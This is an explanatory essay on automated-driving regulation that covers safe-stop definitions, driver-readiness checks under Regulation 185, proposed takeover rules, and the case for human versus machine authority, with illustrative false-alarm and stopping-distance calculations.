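The definition of a safe stop was still under discussion in 2026. Under a proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up stationary with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing, though how it gets there may vary with the situation. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to an earlier draft that held features without a fallback user to a lower standard. In SAE's view, features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave their domain. That seems right, since a vehicle with nobody to move it afterwards has, if anything, more need of a good stopping place.

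The regulation relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it puts more weight on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring after sale and on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This approach lets the rules cover everything from motorway cars to shuttles, but it also requires an authority to judge whether the manufacturer's argument about slow or sleeping users is convincing.

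### Is the user ready to drive?

Under Regulation 185, a user has to be "suitably engaged" before she takes over, and one test is whether she has looked at the area relevant to driving. A guidance proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, a look at one zone might be enough, though a user who had looked only at her speedometer would know very little about the traffic around her. At Level 2, by contrast, Regulation 171 counts a look at the instruments as looking away from the road.

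Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed stricter rules. Their proposals of September and October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, had not become part of the regulation. They would change several steps of a takeover:

- **Before it starts:** a feature that needs no fallback user would begin to switch off only if it can assess the user as available to drive. The current wording could suggest that it must begin whenever she asks.
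- **Proof of readiness:** she would have to be in a position to use the controls, and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. The first condition would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel.
- **During the transfer:** the system would reduce its control gradually as she takes over, and could increase it again if the car starts to move unsafely.
- **If she is not ready in time:** the system would end the transfer. If the system had started it, the car would go to a mitigated risk condition. If she had started it, the car could simply go on driving.

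The last rule sensibly treats an unready user differently depending on who started the transfer. If the system started it, the automation may be close to its limits, but if the user did, the automation may be working normally and stopping on a motorway would be a pointless risk. The system would also have to tell the user promptly that it had ended the transfer and why, so the driver who smells burning would know to ask for a stop instead.

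The proposal on gradual transfer gives the system more authority than it first seems to. If the system fails to detect a child, it might misclassify a driver's swerve around the child as a loss of control. Counteracting her steering could then cause the crash she was trying to avoid. Regulation 157 already allows something similar when the driver's input is about to cause a collision. Both provisions are safest when the system has strong evidence of a specific danger, such as a car beside her.

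### The case for human authority

People can notice things that the car doesn't. The driver may smell smoke, see a police officer waving or know that her passenger is having an allergic reaction. If the car can overrule her, it may prevent her from responding to something it hasn't detected.

A driver's bad decision affects one car, but a faulty software update could make thousands of cars stop or prevent their drivers from taking control in the same conditions. A person who remains legally responsible for driving can also fairly complain if software stops her from doing it. This complaint is weaker at Level 4, where SAE treats her as a passenger.

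False alarms are the most practical objection to letting a car stop by itself. Serious medical emergencies at the wheel are rare, so even a good detector can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a driver loses consciousness once in a million hours of driving and the system detects 95% of these cases. Suppose it also mistakes a healthy driver for an unconscious one once in 100,000 hours. (All these figures are invented.) In a million hours, it would make about 0.95 justified stops and 10 unjustified ones:

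0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%

Now add a warning that 99% of healthy drivers answer in time. The unjustified stops fall from 10 to 0.1:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.1) ≈ 90%

So the chance to cancel both respects the driver's wishes and tests whether she is conscious. This makes her silence much better evidence than it was under Sheridan's veto rule, where a healthy driver might be undecided. The calculation assumes that no unconscious driver cancels the stop by slumping onto the pedals.

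### The case for machine authority

A car can't get permission from an unconscious driver, and asking takes too long if a crash is a second away. Inagaki's argument about pilots aborting a take-off applies just as well to cars, and Bakos's compromise also exempts emergency stops from approval.

The strongest objection to this is that a stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, and another driver approaches at 130 km/h. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², she needs

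36.1 × 1.5 + 36.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 147 metres

to stop behind it. On a clear day she probably has that much room. Just over a hill, in fog or behind a van that changes lanes at the last moment, she may not.

Whether the stop is worth this risk depends on the alternative. If the driver has fainted and her car has no automation that can continue safely, stopping in the lane is clearly better than leaving the car uncontrolled. If she is healthy and has only missed a warning, the stop turns a working car into an obstacle. For a Level 4 car with a minor fault, SAE allows the system to compare the risks of continuing, pulling off the road or stopping in place. Driving slowly to the next exit could be the safest option.

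Subaru's roadside stop would reduce the danger from traffic behind if the car can find a clear space and check for vehicles and cyclists on the way. But a false alarm would frighten the driver more, because the car would leave its lane without her consent. A car that leaves its lane should therefore need stronger evidence that she is incapacitated than one that only slows down, and it should keep warning her until it has stopped.
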